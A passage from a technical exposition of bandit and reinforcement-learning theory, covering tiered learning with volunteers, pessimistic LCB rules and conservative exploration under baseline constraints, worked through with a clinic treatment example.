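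From round 10,000 on, the probability of a wrong choice in round k is at most 2/k^2.2 + 2/k^1.2. These bounds add up to less than 1.6, however long the run continues, so the cautious group loses at most another 0.32 in expectation. The sum is finite only because 2α − 1 is greater than 1, and with α = 1 it would grow logarithmically with the number of rounds.

The proof treats every choice before round 10,000 as wrong, which allows up to 2,000 in regret. This makes the guarantee a poor guide to when the arrangement helps, because UCB's bound with these widths, about 44 log f(T), doesn't reach 2,000 until T is about 900 million.

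The actual loss should be far smaller. UCB keeps the upper bounds of the two actions nearly level, so the action with the higher average has more pulls and a narrower confidence interval. Its lower bound is therefore higher too, and the LCB rule picks the worse action mainly when that action has the higher average. By round 1,000, UCB will typically have pulled the worse action about 220 times and the better one about 780 times. For rewards of 0 or 1, reversing the order of the averages would then take a deviation of about five standard deviations. The volunteers' regret is typically about 133 after 10,000 rounds and 322 after a million, and it keeps growing.

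### Grouping the actions by gap

With many actions, the two lemmas alone give a bound of order A/Δmin², ignoring logarithmic factors, where Δmin is the smallest positive gap. This bound is loose because it assumes that even a terrible action remains a candidate until the learner has distinguished the closest pair.

To improve it, Huang and colleagues compare each action i with the group of actions whose gaps are at most half of Δᵢ. The LCB rule stops taking action i once any action in this group, not necessarily the best one, has about 32α log f(k) / Δᵢ² pulls. UCB takes the actions outside the group too rarely to use up all the rounds, so the remaining pulls go to the group and at least one of its members gets enough of them. The LCB rule therefore stops taking action i after about A/Δᵢ² rounds.

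The bad actions drop out first, so the most the cautious group can lose per round falls over time. The three treatments from the first section have cure rates of 70, 60 and 40 percent. Without constants and logarithms, the crude calculation gives 3/0.1² = 300 rounds with a loss of up to 0.3 each, or 90 in total. The finer calculation gives a loss of up to 0.3 for only the first 3/0.3², or about 33, rounds and up to 0.1 for the other 267, or about 37 in total.

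With the actions numbered from worst to best, the full bound is of order

A/(α − 1) + α Σᵢ (A − i) · (1/Δᵢ − Δᵢ/Δᵢ₋₁²)

up to logarithms of A and 1/Δmin. The sum runs over the worse actions, and the last fraction is zero for the worst one. The subtraction removes rounds that the bound has already counted for a worse action. If all gaps are equal, the total is about A/Δmin. If one action is close to the best and the rest are far behind, it is only about 1/Δmin.

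### How much of this is due to pessimism

Other rules can also achieve constant regret from someone else's exploration. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, study a "free rider" who watches another learner, such as a diner who reads restaurant reviews. They prove that the free rider can have constant regret, instead of a lone learner's logarithmic regret, if the other learner is very likely to have taken each action at least a sufficiently large multiple of log t times by round t.

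The observer can identify the best action from the other learner's pull counts alone, without seeing any rewards. If that learner's regret is very likely to grow more slowly than t, the best action must eventually account for most of the learner's pulls. Copying the most frequent action is therefore safe when the log comes from a learner known to have low regret, although it was risky with a log of unknown origin.

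Avner, Mannor and Shamir (2012), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation in Multi-Armed Bandits*, separated exploration from exploitation within a single learner. In each round the learner chooses one action to use and another to observe. It incurs only the first action's loss and sees only the second's. A radio, for example, can transmit on one channel while listening to another. Kim, Lee and Oh (2025), in *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Decoupled Bandits*, get constant regret of order A/Δmin in this setting without confidence bounds. Their learner subtracts random amounts from the estimated total losses and uses the action with the lowest result. It chooses the action to observe at random, with higher probabilities for actions that look good so far.

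Unlike a greedy rule, the LCB rule needs no minimum number of pulls for the worse actions. Its first lemma puts a condition only on the better action's count, whereas a greedy observer can be misled by a lucky average from an action that the volunteers have nearly abandoned. The LCB rule therefore suits data from volunteers whose learner explores as little as it can. Huang and colleagues require this learner to have near-optimal regret because the volunteers' outcomes matter too. In the decoupled setting, watching an action adds no regret, so the theory sets no limit on how bad the watched actions may be.

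Pessimism also extends more easily to decisions with several steps. The earlier decoupled methods divide each observed loss by the probability of observing that action. Huang and colleagues point out that these inverse-probability weights multiply over an episode, so the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With two equally likely actions at each of 20 steps, a particular sequence of actions occurs about once in a million episodes.

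### From single choices to whole episodes

In an MDP, the volunteers follow an online learner with logarithmic regret, and the cautious group follows the policy that pessimistic value iteration computes from the volunteers' episodes. The earlier guarantee for logged data bounds the loss by twice the sum of the widths along the best path. Applying this guarantee in every episode would not give a constant regret bound, because widths of order 1/√k in episode k add up to order √K over K episodes.

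Huang and colleagues remove small errors from the bound by clipping, which means replacing any error below a threshold ε by zero. If there is a single best policy and episodes have H steps, the threshold is

ε = Δmin / (2H + 2)

Clipping is valid because a wrong action in any state lowers the value by at least Δmin. If every one-step error along the best path is below ε, the errors add up to less than Δmin/2, which is too little to make a wrong action look best. The loss is then zero, even though the value estimates are slightly off. Each state and action on the best path therefore contributes to the bound only until its width falls below the threshold.

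We next show that the volunteers visit those states often enough. In an episode where they depart from optimal behaviour, they lose at least Δmin from that point on, so the expected number of such episodes is at most their regret divided by Δmin. If their regret is 50 after 10,000 episodes and Δmin is 0.1, at most 500 episodes contain a departure on average. A state that the best policy reaches in 20 percent of episodes then has at least 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 expected visits with the best action. Coverage at this state, as defined for logged data, is therefore at worst 2,000/1,500 ≈ 1.33, and it approaches 1 as the log grows because the regret rises only logarithmically.

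The guarantee takes longer for rare states. If the best policy reaches a state in only 1 percent of episodes, the same calculation gives 100 − 500, which is negative, so there is no guarantee yet. Halving how often the best policy reaches a state makes the wait about twice as long, but it also halves each cautious user's chance of reaching that state in the meantime. These two effects nearly cancel, so the bound depends on the state's rarity only through a logarithm.

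Huang and colleagues prove that this logarithm is unavoidable if the only requirement on the volunteers' learner is low regret. For example, the learner might always take a wrong action in a state that one episode in 1,000 reaches, adding 0.1 to its regret each time. After 10,000 episodes this adds up to a regret of only 1, but the log has no data on the right action in that state. Cautious users who reach it get no benefit from the volunteers, and the group's low average regret hides this.

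If several policies are equally good, the volunteers may keep switching among them, so it isn't obvious that any one policy gets enough data. The proof takes the sequence of optimal policies closest to what the volunteers did and discards every policy that uses a rarely visited state-action pair. The cut-off for "rarely" is low enough that at least half of the sequence remains. A random mixture of the remaining policies is then an optimal policy with enough data on every pair it uses.

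However, the bound gets much worse. With S states, A actions and H steps, the clipping threshold falls to d·Δmin / (2SAH), where d is the smallest positive probability with which any optimal policy reaches a state-action pair. For five states, five actions, five steps and d = 0.01, the threshold is Δmin/25,000, compared with Δmin/12 when the optimal policy is unique.

The proof requires the probability that the volunteers' algorithm exceeds its regret bound to keep falling over time, but many existing algorithms fix this probability at the start. Huang and colleagues therefore restart the algorithm in stages, each twice as long as the one before and with a lower probability of exceeding the bound. During the first half of a stage, the cautious group keeps using policies from the previous stage. The cautious group's regret stays constant, but the volunteers' regret rises from order log K to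 order log² K.

The simulations use three randomly generated MDPs with five states, five actions and five steps, and smallest gaps of about 0.0015, 0.003 and 0.009. Averaged over ten runs, the volunteers' regret keeps rising while the cautious group's levels off, and both tend to be lower when the gap is larger. The simulations depart from the theory by giving both learners data from both groups and by multiplying their widths by 0.25. The widths were reduced because the full ones kept the value estimates out of their possible range for a long time. The results show that the arrangement can work with narrower widths than the proof requires. They do not isolate the effect of pessimism, because the simulations do not include a greedy policy learned from the same data for comparison.

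### What happens when the gaps are tiny

Constant regret does not grow with the number of rounds for a fixed problem, but the constant can be very large. If the gap in the two-action calculation is 0.01 instead of 0.2, the guarantee starts only at about round 6.2 million, and the bound on the loss rises from 2,000 to about 62,000. In MDPs the bound grows faster as the gap shrinks, on the order of 1/Δmin², because the volunteers' regret is inversely proportional to the gap and the proof divides it by the gap again. Huang and colleagues conjecture that stronger assumptions about the volunteers' learner would improve this dependence.

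If the gaps can be arbitrarily small, separating the groups does not improve the order of the cautious group's worst-case regret. Huang and colleagues prove that for any pair of algorithms, some MDP gives the cautious group regret of at least order √(H³SAK), the same order as for an ordinary online learner. This holds even if the volunteers' algorithm is designed only to collect the best possible data, regardless of its own regret.

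The proof turns the cautious group's learner into a method for finding one good policy. The method runs both learners for K episodes, then picks one of the cautious group's K policies at random. The expected loss of this policy is the group's regret divided by K. By an earlier theorem, on some MDP no method can reliably get this loss below order √(H³SA/K) from K episodes. Multiplying by K gives the lower bound on the group's regret, which is of order √(H³SAK). Avner and colleagues note a similar limit for decoupled bandits, where the usual worst-case bound of order √(A·T) still applies.

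This is consistent with constant regret, because the bound is constant in T only for a fixed Δ. For two actions, the bound is of order 1/Δ. If Δ is about 1/√T, the bound is of order √T, and the volunteers' data cannot distinguish the actions before the run ends.

### Who bears the cost of exploring

Part of the cautious group's gain is regret shifted to the volunteers, who now do nearly all the exploring. Suppose 100,000 of a million patients are volunteers, and the two treatments again differ by 0.2. If UCB chooses everyone's treatment, total regret is typically about 322, and the volunteers' share is 32. If UCB chooses only for the volunteers, their regret is about 237, more than seven times as much. The total still falls, because the LCB rule rarely picks the worse treatment after the early rounds and should remove most of the other patients' 290.

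The cautious patients' total loss also depends on the ratio between the groups. While waiting for the same amount of data, nine cautious patients per volunteer accumulate nine times the loss that one per volunteer would.

Huang and colleagues justify the transfer by consent or compensation. Their volunteers are patients who prefer a promising new treatment despite its risks, or people paid to take part. Another of their examples is an online platform that explores on users of its free service and reserves the tested policy for paying customers. The free service is the compensation. Consent is harder to defend in that case, because people who sign up for a free product may not know that it exposes them to more experiments. Jung and colleagues treat the same effect as a question of fairness, since a free rider leaves its share of exploration to others. Regret measures how much reward each group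 loses, so it can't be used to judge whether a payment makes up for the loss.

### Groups that respond differently

Huang and colleagues' guarantees depend on the assumption that both groups respond identically to every action. If the best treatment for volunteers is not the best for cautious patients, the LCB rule selects the wrong treatment for the cautious group with increasing statistical confidence, and that group's regret grows linearly.

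Huang and He (2023), in *Robust Knowledge Transfer in Tiered RL*, address this by also using the cautious group's own results. In each round, their bandit algorithm finds the action with the highest lower bound in the volunteers' data and checks two conditions:

1. The action accounts for more than half of the volunteers' pulls.
2. Its lower bound among volunteers is no more than ε above its upper bound among cautious users.

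If both hold, the cautious user gets this action. Otherwise the algorithm uses UCB on the cautious group's own data.

Suppose treatment X cures 70 percent of volunteers and 50 percent of cautious patients, and treatment Y does the reverse. The gap is 0.2 in each group, and ε is a quarter of that, 0.05. At first the cautious group's interval for X is wide, so the check passes and the cautious patients get X. Each result narrows the interval, so the mistake corrects itself. If the averages are accurate and the volunteers' estimate is already precise, the check fails for good once the width is below 0.15, because 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.70.

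This works only if the volunteers' best average is not much lower than the cautious group's best. Huang and He call this condition optimal value dominance, and in a bandit it allows a shortfall of at most half the smallest gap. The condition fails if, for example, X cures 60 percent of both groups, while Y cures 40 percent of volunteers and 80 percent of cautious patients. The two groups' results for X agree, so the check keeps passing and no cautious patient gets Y.

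No algorithm can avoid this problem entirely. Huang and He prove that, without the condition, a learner cannot have both constant regret when the groups are identical and sublinear regret whenever they differ, even if it knows everything about the volunteers. To discover that Y is better for cautious patients, the learner would have to keep trying Y on them, and its regret would then no longer be constant when the groups are identical. Adding a bonus to the volunteers' rewards makes the condition hold artificially, but the groups may then no longer look similar enough for any transfer.

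When the condition holds, the cautious group's regret is at most logarithmic. It is constant if both groups have the same best action and that action's average among volunteers exceeds its average in the cautious group by no more than ε. The constant is of order Σᵢ (1/Δᵢ) · log(A/Δmin), which improves on the earlier bound even for identical groups. The result requires a unique best action, and the learner needs a positive lower bound on the smallest gap to set ε. A better algorithm could not relax the similarity requirement much, because a second impossibility theorem applies once the allowed difference reaches half the smallest gap.

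In an MDP, the check happens separately in each state, and regret can be constant in some states and logarithmic in others. The volunteers can help only in states that their own best policy visits often enough. Several groups of volunteers can together cover more states. The algorithm for this case relies on one group until that group's check fails, then gives priority to another group that recommends the same action.

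Huang and He tested this on a small MDP with 15 combinations of state and step. One group of volunteers provided usable information for 6 of these, two groups for 9, and five groups for 13. Over ten million episodes, regret was lower with more groups. When the transfer began after 500,000 episodes, the cautious group's regret rose sharply for a short time while the algorithm learned which recommendations to reject. Some cautious users must therefore receive bad recommendations before the algorithm can protect against misleading volunteers.

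If the learner knows how users differ, it can sometimes correct for the difference. In one of Jung and colleagues' models, each diner gives fixed weights to restaurant features such as noise or decor, and the reward is the weighted sum of those features. A free rider has constant regret if its weights are a suitably small linear combination of other diners' weights and those diners keep trying every restaurant often enough. The free rider must know both the other diners' weights and their rewards. If it lacks either, its regret grows at least logarithmically in some cases.

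## A lower bound used to keep exploration above a baseline

In the tiered arrangement, volunteers bore the cost of exploring. A clinic without volunteers has to explore on its own patients, but it can limit how much they lose. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, study a learner with one baseline action, whose average reward μ₀ it knows, and A alternatives. In every round t, the average rewards of the actions taken so far must add up to at least a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would have earned:

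Σₛ μ(aₛ) ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t

In one example, a company wants to test new website content but can't afford to lose more than 10 percent of its revenue at any point, so α is 0.1. The constraint must hold in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

The learner still explores by the UCB rule. The lower bound only decides whether it can afford the action that UCB proposes.

### The budget test

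The budget is the left side of the constraint minus the right side. Each round with the baseline adds αμ₀ to it, and each round with an action worse than (1 − α)μ₀ reduces it. The learner does not know the alternatives' true averages, so it works with a lower bound on the budget. In each round, Conservative UCB does the following:

1. Find the action with the highest upper confidence bound.
2. Add up the current lower bounds of all actions taken so far and of the proposed action, then subtract (1 − α)μ₀t. The baseline counts at its known average, and negative lower bounds count as zero.
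3. If the result is zero or more, take the proposed action. Otherwise take the baseline.

Suppose the baseline treatment cures 60 percent of patients and α is 0.1, so the clinic must average at least 0.54 expected cures per patient. A new treatment cures 70 percent, and for simplicity the estimate of its cure rate is always exactly right. With T = 10,000 and the width √(2 log T / N) from earlier sections, UCB proposes the new treatment every time.

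| Round | Baseline so far | New so far | Lower bound of new | Budget if tried | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.54 | Baseline |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.48 | Baseline |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | New |
| 11 | 9 | 1 | 0 | −0.54 | Baseline |
| 20 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | New |
| 555 | 454 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.05 | New |
| 651 | 482 | 168 | 0.37 | −0.001 | Baseline |
| 652 | 483 | 168 | 0.37 | 0.06 | New |

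The new treatment's lower bound doesn't rise above zero until after 38 trials. Until then, the clinic counts no benefit from it and must give nine patients the baseline treatment for each trial. After that, each trial requires fewer baseline patients, and from round 652 on, the clinic always uses the new treatment. Each of the 483 baseline rounds adds 0.1 to the regret, for a total of 48, compared with 1,000 if the clinic had never explored.

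If the new treatment cured only 40 percent of patients, UCB would propose it 461 times before dropping it. The test would still allow all of these trials but would spread them over 3,075 patients. The baseline would be the best action in this case, so the rounds spent on it would add no regret.

A learner that selects actions only by their LCB can underestimate a good action forever. Here, an underestimate only delays exploration, because each round spent on the baseline adds to the budget until it is large enough for the next trial.

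### Splitting the regret

Regret now has two parts:

R(T) = Σᵢ Δᵢ·Nᵢ + Δ₀·N₀

The first part covers the alternatives and the second covers the baseline, which has gap Δ₀. The UCB argument bounds the first part as before. Wu and colleagues use the width √(L/Nᵢ) with L = 2 log(A·T³/δ), so on the clean event the learner takes each suboptimal alternative i at most 4L/Δᵢ² + 1 times. Replacing some of UCB's proposals with the baseline does not raise this bound.

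To bound N₀, consider the last round in which the test fails. The budget that the baseline has contributed by then is too small to cover the alternatives' shortfall, so

αμ₀·N₀ < 1 + Σᵢ Nᵢ·[(1 − α)μ₀ − λᵢ]

where λᵢ is the lower bound of alternative i and the counts are those before that round. On the clean event, λᵢ is at most two widths below μᵢ, and the shortfall of alternative i is therefore at most

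Nᵢ·[(1 − α)μ₀ − μᵢ] + 2√(L·Nᵢ)

The first term is the actual reward lost by playing alternative i instead of earning the target, and the second comes from uncertainty. If the alternative is below the target, UCB's limit on Nᵢ keeps both terms small. If it is above the target, the first term is negative and its magnitude grows in proportion to Nᵢ, while the second grows only with √Nᵢ. Their sum therefore rises to a maximum of L/(μᵢ − (1 − α)μ₀), then decreases as Nᵢ grows.

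In the clinic, the estimate has no error, so only one width counts and the peak is a quarter as high, at 18.4/(4 × 0.16), or about 29 cures. At 0.06 cures per baseline round, reaching that peak takes about 480 rounds, close to the 483 in the simulation.

Putting the two parts together, Wu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that the constraint holds and that regret is at most

Σᵢ (4L/Δᵢ + Δᵢ) + 2(A + 1)Δ₀/(αμ₀) + (6L/(αμ₀))·Σᵢ Δ₀/max(Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ)

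with probability at least 1 − δ. The first sum runs over the worse alternatives and is UCB's usual regret. (The published proof lets λᵢ fall only one width below μᵢ. Allowing for two changes the 6 to an 8 and leaves the order the same.) Each fraction in the last sum is at most 2, so the constraint adds at most order A·L/(αμ₀). In the worst case, total regret is of order √(A·T·L) + A·L/(αμ₀). The added cost is small when the baseline is nearly optimal, because rounds spent on it then lose little.

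A learner that does not know μ₀ can estimate it and use the upper end of the confidence interval to set the target. This changes the 6 in the theorem to a 7.

Wu and colleagues simulated a baseline with an average reward of 0.5, one alternative at 0.6 and three at 0.4. With α = 0.1, the average regret per round was eventually almost as low as UCB's. The theorem's regret bound is much looser. For this problem with δ = 1/T, it is lower than the regret of always taking the baseline only after about 380,000 rounds.

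### What any conservative learner must pay

Wu and colleagues also prove that some problem forces a regret of at least

max( A/(51·αμ₀), √(A·T)/7.2 )

on any learner that meets the constraint, provided that T is large enough and μ₀ is not too close to 0 or 1. The second expression is the usual cost of learning. The first comes from a problem in which every alternative is worse than the baseline by Δ = A/(4αμ₀T). To rule out that one of them is in fact better by Δ, the learner needs about 1/(4Δ²) pulls of each. Those pulls would cost A/(4Δ) = αμ₀T, which is the entire loss that the constraint permits. A learner that cannot afford them will sometimes miss a better alternative and lose about Δ·T = A/(4αμ₀).

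The proof uses the constraint only in the last round, so the worst-case bound also holds for a learner that falls behind the baseline and catches up by then. Unbalanced MOSS, a learner of this kind, did very well on regret in the simulations because it explored early, but it broke the constraint in the early rounds.

### Saving the whole budget first

A simpler method, BudgetFirst, plays the baseline action until it has built up enough budget to cover UCB's worst-case regret over the whole run, then follows UCB without further tests. If UCB's regret after m rounds is at most C√m, the baseline phase lasts C√T/(αμ₀) rounds. This multiplies the usual regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀), whereas Conservative UCB adds a separate term to it.

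Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, show that most of this difference comes from a loose analysis of BudgetFirst. UCB's regret is measured against the best action, which earns αμ₀ + Δ₀ more per round than the constraint demands. After m exploratory rounds, the learner is therefore behind the target by at most

C√m − (αμ₀ + Δ₀)·m

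This amount is largest when m = C²/(4(αμ₀ + Δ₀)²), where it equals C²/(4(αμ₀ + Δ₀)). This maximum does not depend on T, and saving that much takes C²/(4αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)) baseline rounds.

With C = 10, μ₀ = 0.5, α = 0.1, Δ₀ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the original calculation requires 200,000 baseline rounds, which lose 20,000. The sharper one requires 3,333 rounds, which lose 333. UCB's own bound is 10,000 in both cases. A learner that doesn't know Δ₀ can set it to zero in the formula and play the baseline for 10,000 rounds, which lose 1,000.

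For bandits, C² is of order A up to logarithmic factors, so the sharper calculation gives an added regret of order A·Δ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)). Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form. They also show that a learner that tests its budget in every round, as Conservative UCB does, achieves this order without knowing Δ₀. Saving first is therefore as good as testing every round in the worst case when Δ₀ is known. In practice, though, a learner that tests every round can stop saving as soon as the alternatives turn out to be good.

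### The cost of loose lower bounds

*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) compares Conservative UCB with a version that checks the constraint exactly, using the true average rewards. No real learner could do this, but the comparison separates the regret caused by the constraint from the regret caused by not knowing whether it holds. In the paper's simulations, the exact version had almost the same regret as UCB, while Conservative UCB had much more, so most of the extra regret came from loose lower bounds.

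In the clinic example, the new treatment cures 70 percent of patients and the target is 54 percent, so an exact check would allow it from the first patient on. All 483 baseline rounds therefore result from the clinic's uncertainty. If the new treatment cured 40 percent, an exact check would require 1,076 baseline rounds to offset the 461 trials, while the lower bound would require 2,614.

One remedy is to bound the total reward directly. Conservative UCB subtracts a separate width for each action, as if every estimate were too high at once. But the learner has already received the rewards from past rounds, and their sum differs from the sum of the true averages only by noise that largely cancels out. Garcelon and colleagues therefore start from the rewards received and subtract a single margin for this noise. They get the margin from a martingale inequality, which remains valid when earlier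 rewards influence later choices.

Suppose the learner has taken each of nine alternatives 100 times, with T = 10,000. The separate widths are 0.43 per pull, which gives a total deduction of 386. A single width of the same form for all 900 rewards gives a deduction of 129. With A alternatives in equal use, the single width makes the deduction smaller by a factor of √A, so it doesn't help the clinic, which has only one alternative. The proposed action still needs its own lower bound, because the learner has not yet seen its next reward.

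The other remedy changes what the learner does when the action UCB selects fails the test. Wu and colleagues had suggested playing the action with the highest lower bound instead of the baseline. Garcelon and colleagues have the learner play the action with the highest upper bound among those that pass, as long as that upper bound is above the baseline's average. The learner can then gain information in rounds when it would otherwise play the baseline.

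Both changes were tested on 70 randomly generated problems, each with ten actions, α = 0.05 and the fourth-best action as the baseline. On the problem where the combined method had the smallest advantage, the single margin reduced regret by 43 percent over a million rounds, the new choice rule by 12 percent and both together by 51 percent. The proven regret bound has the same order as before, since Conservative UCB was already nearly optimal in the worst case.

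Garcelon and colleagues also consider a manager who checks the constraint only at fixed intervals. The learner may take any action as long as returning to the baseline would restore the budget by the next check. If the clinic's manager checks after every 100 patients, the first ten can all get the new treatment, because the other 90 add 90 × 0.06 = 5.4 to the budget, which is exactly what ten trials use up when they get no credit. With long enough intervals, the constraint adds nothing to the regret bound. If the checks can come at any time, the learner has to meet the constraint in every round.

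### Many actions described by features

When rewards are linear in d known features, information about one action also helps to estimate others. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) applies the budget test to this setting with an algorithm called CLUCB. The algorithm keeps a set of plausible reward parameters and computes the lowest total reward that any of them implies for the exploratory actions. Its regret is of order d√T, up to logarithms, plus a term of order Δ₀·d²/(αμ₀)² when the baseline's reward is the same in every round. Yang and colleagues report that their lower bound for linear bandits matches this.

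The deduction for m past exploratory rounds is of order √(d·m), while the single margin of Garcelon and colleagues is of order √m. In their simulation with 100 features and 30 actions, however, most of the improvement came from the new choice rule, which alone reduced CLUCB's regret by 38 percent and matched the exact check.

The original constraint applies to expected rewards, so a learner can satisfy it and still receive too little reward through bad luck. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) instead applies the constraint to the rewards actually received, with a baseline that gives a fixed, known reward. The added regret in its bound does not grow with T, whereas the corresponding term in Wu and colleagues' theorem grows logarithmically with T through L.

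The budget test can fail if users only say which of two options they prefer. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) shows that using CLUCB's test unchanged in this setting can lead to linear regret. Comparisons reveal differences in value but not the overall level, so a lower bound on total value may stay loose however much data arrives. The paper replaces value with the probability that an option would beat the best one available, which depends only on differences. The constraint is cumulative over rounds and applies to the better of the two options shown.

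The fallback to the baseline also has to change, because comparing the baseline with itself gives a random result and no information. The learner instead pairs the baseline with the most informative option among those that could still be best. This pair is safe because it contains the baseline, and it lets the learner keep learning in rounds when the constraint rules out unrestricted exploration. For linear values, the regret added by the constraint does not grow with T.

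In simulations with 50 options, ten features and α = 0.05, an unconstrained learner's average score fell to 84 percent of the baseline's and stayed below the required 95 percent for about 100 rounds. The conservative learner's average never fell below 99 percent, but its regret was 1.39 times as high. Deb and colleagues set its confidence widths to a twentieth of their theoretical size, so the theorem does not cover this result. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that full widths make a conservative learner much more cautious than necessary.

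A learner can also gather information about every action while following a randomized baseline, if the baseline takes each one some of the time. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) studies randomized baselines for learners that choose several actions at once and see the reward of each. Its guarantee limits the total expected loss relative to the baseline to a logarithmic amount, which over a long run is stricter than allowing a fixed percentage loss.

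### When a safe step leads to a bad state

In an MDP, the budget may allow an action that leads to a state from which even the baseline earns little. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that returning to the baseline may then fail to rebuild the budget right away. The constraint is also harder to define. If it applied to the rewards received, even the best policy could violate it through bad luck. If it applied to the average over all possible runs of the algorithm, the learner could not estimate that average from the single run it observes. The paper instead compares the expected reward of the sequence of policies the learner has chosen with the expected reward of following the baseline from the start.

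Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm for problems without episodes, CUCRL2, computes an optimistic policy and tests it with pessimistic estimates of its reward and of the rewards of earlier policies. Regret remains of order √T, but the bound on the number of baseline steps also grows as √T, whereas for bandits it is constant up to logarithmic factors. The bound also depends on the longest time any policy takes on average to get from one state to another, because a pessimistic estimate must account for policies that are slow to leave bad states. The regret bound for an ordinary optimistic learner depends only on the time a good policy takes. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on slow policies is avoidable.

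Problems with episodes are easier because each episode starts afresh. The learner can add up lower bounds on the values of its past policies, much as in a bandit, and it needs the baseline in only a logarithmic number of episodes. Let κ be the expected reward per episode that the learner may lose relative to the baseline, and Δ₀ the baseline's gap per episode. For K episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound of order

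√(H³·S·A·K) + H³·S·A·Δ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀))

The paper's algorithm matches it up to logarithmic factors. The second term has the same form as the earlier result for saving first, with κ replacing αμ₀ and H³SA replacing C².

### A constraint in every episode

A cumulative constraint permits large losses after a long successful run. By round 10,000, the clinic's lower bound on its budget has reached about 1,130 cures. The test would then allow the clinic to give about 2,100 patients in a row a treatment that cures nobody. UCB would probably stop choosing that treatment much sooner, but the constraint would not require it to.

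*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires the policy in every episode to have an expected reward of at least γ, which is κ below the baseline's value. The learner can no longer use surplus reward from earlier episodes to offset a shortfall in a later one, but it can still use the tolerance κ within each episode by mixing the baseline with an optimistic policy.

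StepMix considers policies that follow the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy for the rest. It computes a lower bound on the value of each and finds the smallest h for which this bound is at least γ, the value required for safety. Then it mixes this policy with the one that switches to the optimistic policy one step earlier. If their lower bounds are 2.5 and 1.5 and γ is 2.2, the learner gives the second policy a weight of 0.3, because 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 2.2. If even the baseline's lower bound is below γ, the learner follows the baseline, which is known to be safe, and uses the data to improve its estimates.

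The main regret term is still √(H³SAK), and the leading added term is of order H³SA·Δ₀/κ². Li and colleagues describe this as matching the lower bound for the cumulative constraint up to a constant, which holds when Δ₀ is not much larger than κ. In general, the ratio of the added term to the lower bound is 1 + Δ₀/κ, which is 11 for a baseline gap Δ₀ of 1 and a tolerance κ of 0.1. In their simulations with five states, five actions and three steps, StepMix never violated the constraint, while an unconstrained optimistic learner violated it in early episodes.

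Randomizing between whole policies gives weaker protection. In a variant called EpsMix, the learner draws either the baseline or the optimistic policy at the start of each episode. The expected reward before the draw is at least γ, but the drawn policy may have a lower expected reward. For example, a patient who gets the optimistic policy is not made safer by the chance that another patient might have received the baseline.

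Some recent work applies the limit to single decisions. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every action to have at least a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's expected reward. Such guarantees can be incompatible with learning. *Online Algorithms for Repeated Optimal Stopping* (2025) studies a learner that repeatedly decides when to accept one of a series of offers. With only partial feedback, no algorithm can reliably match its baseline guarantee in every round and keep regret sublinear. Even with full feedback, a learner cannot achieve both if it fixes in advance how often to use the baseline. It has to decide when to use the baseline from its current estimates, as the budget test does.

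## Logged data followed by live decisions

A clinic with years of records and new patients to treat can use the records both to estimate how well treatments work and to set a baseline to improve on. Conservative UCB needed a known baseline action. Here the natural baseline is the mix of treatments the doctors used to give, and the clinic knows its average result only roughly. If few patients are still to come, the clinic should rely on its records because it has little time to benefit from an experiment. If many are still to come, it should explore. The clinic may not know in advance which case applies.

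### Two standards of comparison

Let nᵢ be the number of logged records of action i, and N the total. The logging policy earns μ_log = Σᵢ (nᵢ/N)·μᵢ per round on average. Regret against the logging policy is

R_log(T) = E[ Σₜ (μ_log − μ(aₜ)) ]

Regret against the log is negative if the learner does better than the log. Subtracting it from the usual regret R(T) leaves T·(μ⋆ − μ_log), which is the same for every learner, so the two measures rank the LCB and UCB rules identically on any single problem. But a guarantee has to hold for every problem consistent with the log's counts, and a rule's worst problem can change with the measure, so the two measures can rank the rules differently in the worst case.

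Suppose the log has 975 patients on treatment X, which cures 60 percent, and 25 on treatment Y. The clinic will treat 100 more patients. All estimates are exactly right, and the confidence width for treatment i is bᵢ = √(log(A/δ) / (2nᵢ)) with δ = 1/T², where nᵢ is the number of patients with results on that treatment and grows as live results come in.

| Cure rate of Y | Rule | Regret against the best action | Regret against the log |
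|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | LCB | 0 | −0.5 |
| 40% | UCB | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| 80% | LCB | 20 | 0.5 |
| 80% | UCB | 0 | −19.5 |

The LCB rule gives all 100 patients X whether Y is better or worse. The UCB rule gives Y to 44 patients if Y is worse and to all 100 if Y is better. Across these two cases, UCB's worst-case loss relative to the best action is 8.8, compared with 20 for LCB. Relative to the log, LCB's worst-case loss is 0.5, compared with 8.3 for UCB. LCB loses little relative to the log because when it misses a good treatment that the log hardly contains, the doctors who produced the log hardly used that treatment either.

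The general bound for the LCB rule follows from the fact that a maximum is at least as large as an average. The chosen action's lower bound is at least the average of all the lower bounds, weighted by their shares of the log. On the clean event, each lower bound is at most 2bᵢ below the true value, so the LCB rule loses at most

β = Σᵢ (nᵢ/N)·2bᵢ = (Σᵢ √nᵢ / N)·√(2 log(A/δ))

per round against the logging policy, with the widths taken from the log alone. In the example β is 0.16. An action with no records adds nothing to β, however good it may be.

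### Short, medium and long horizons

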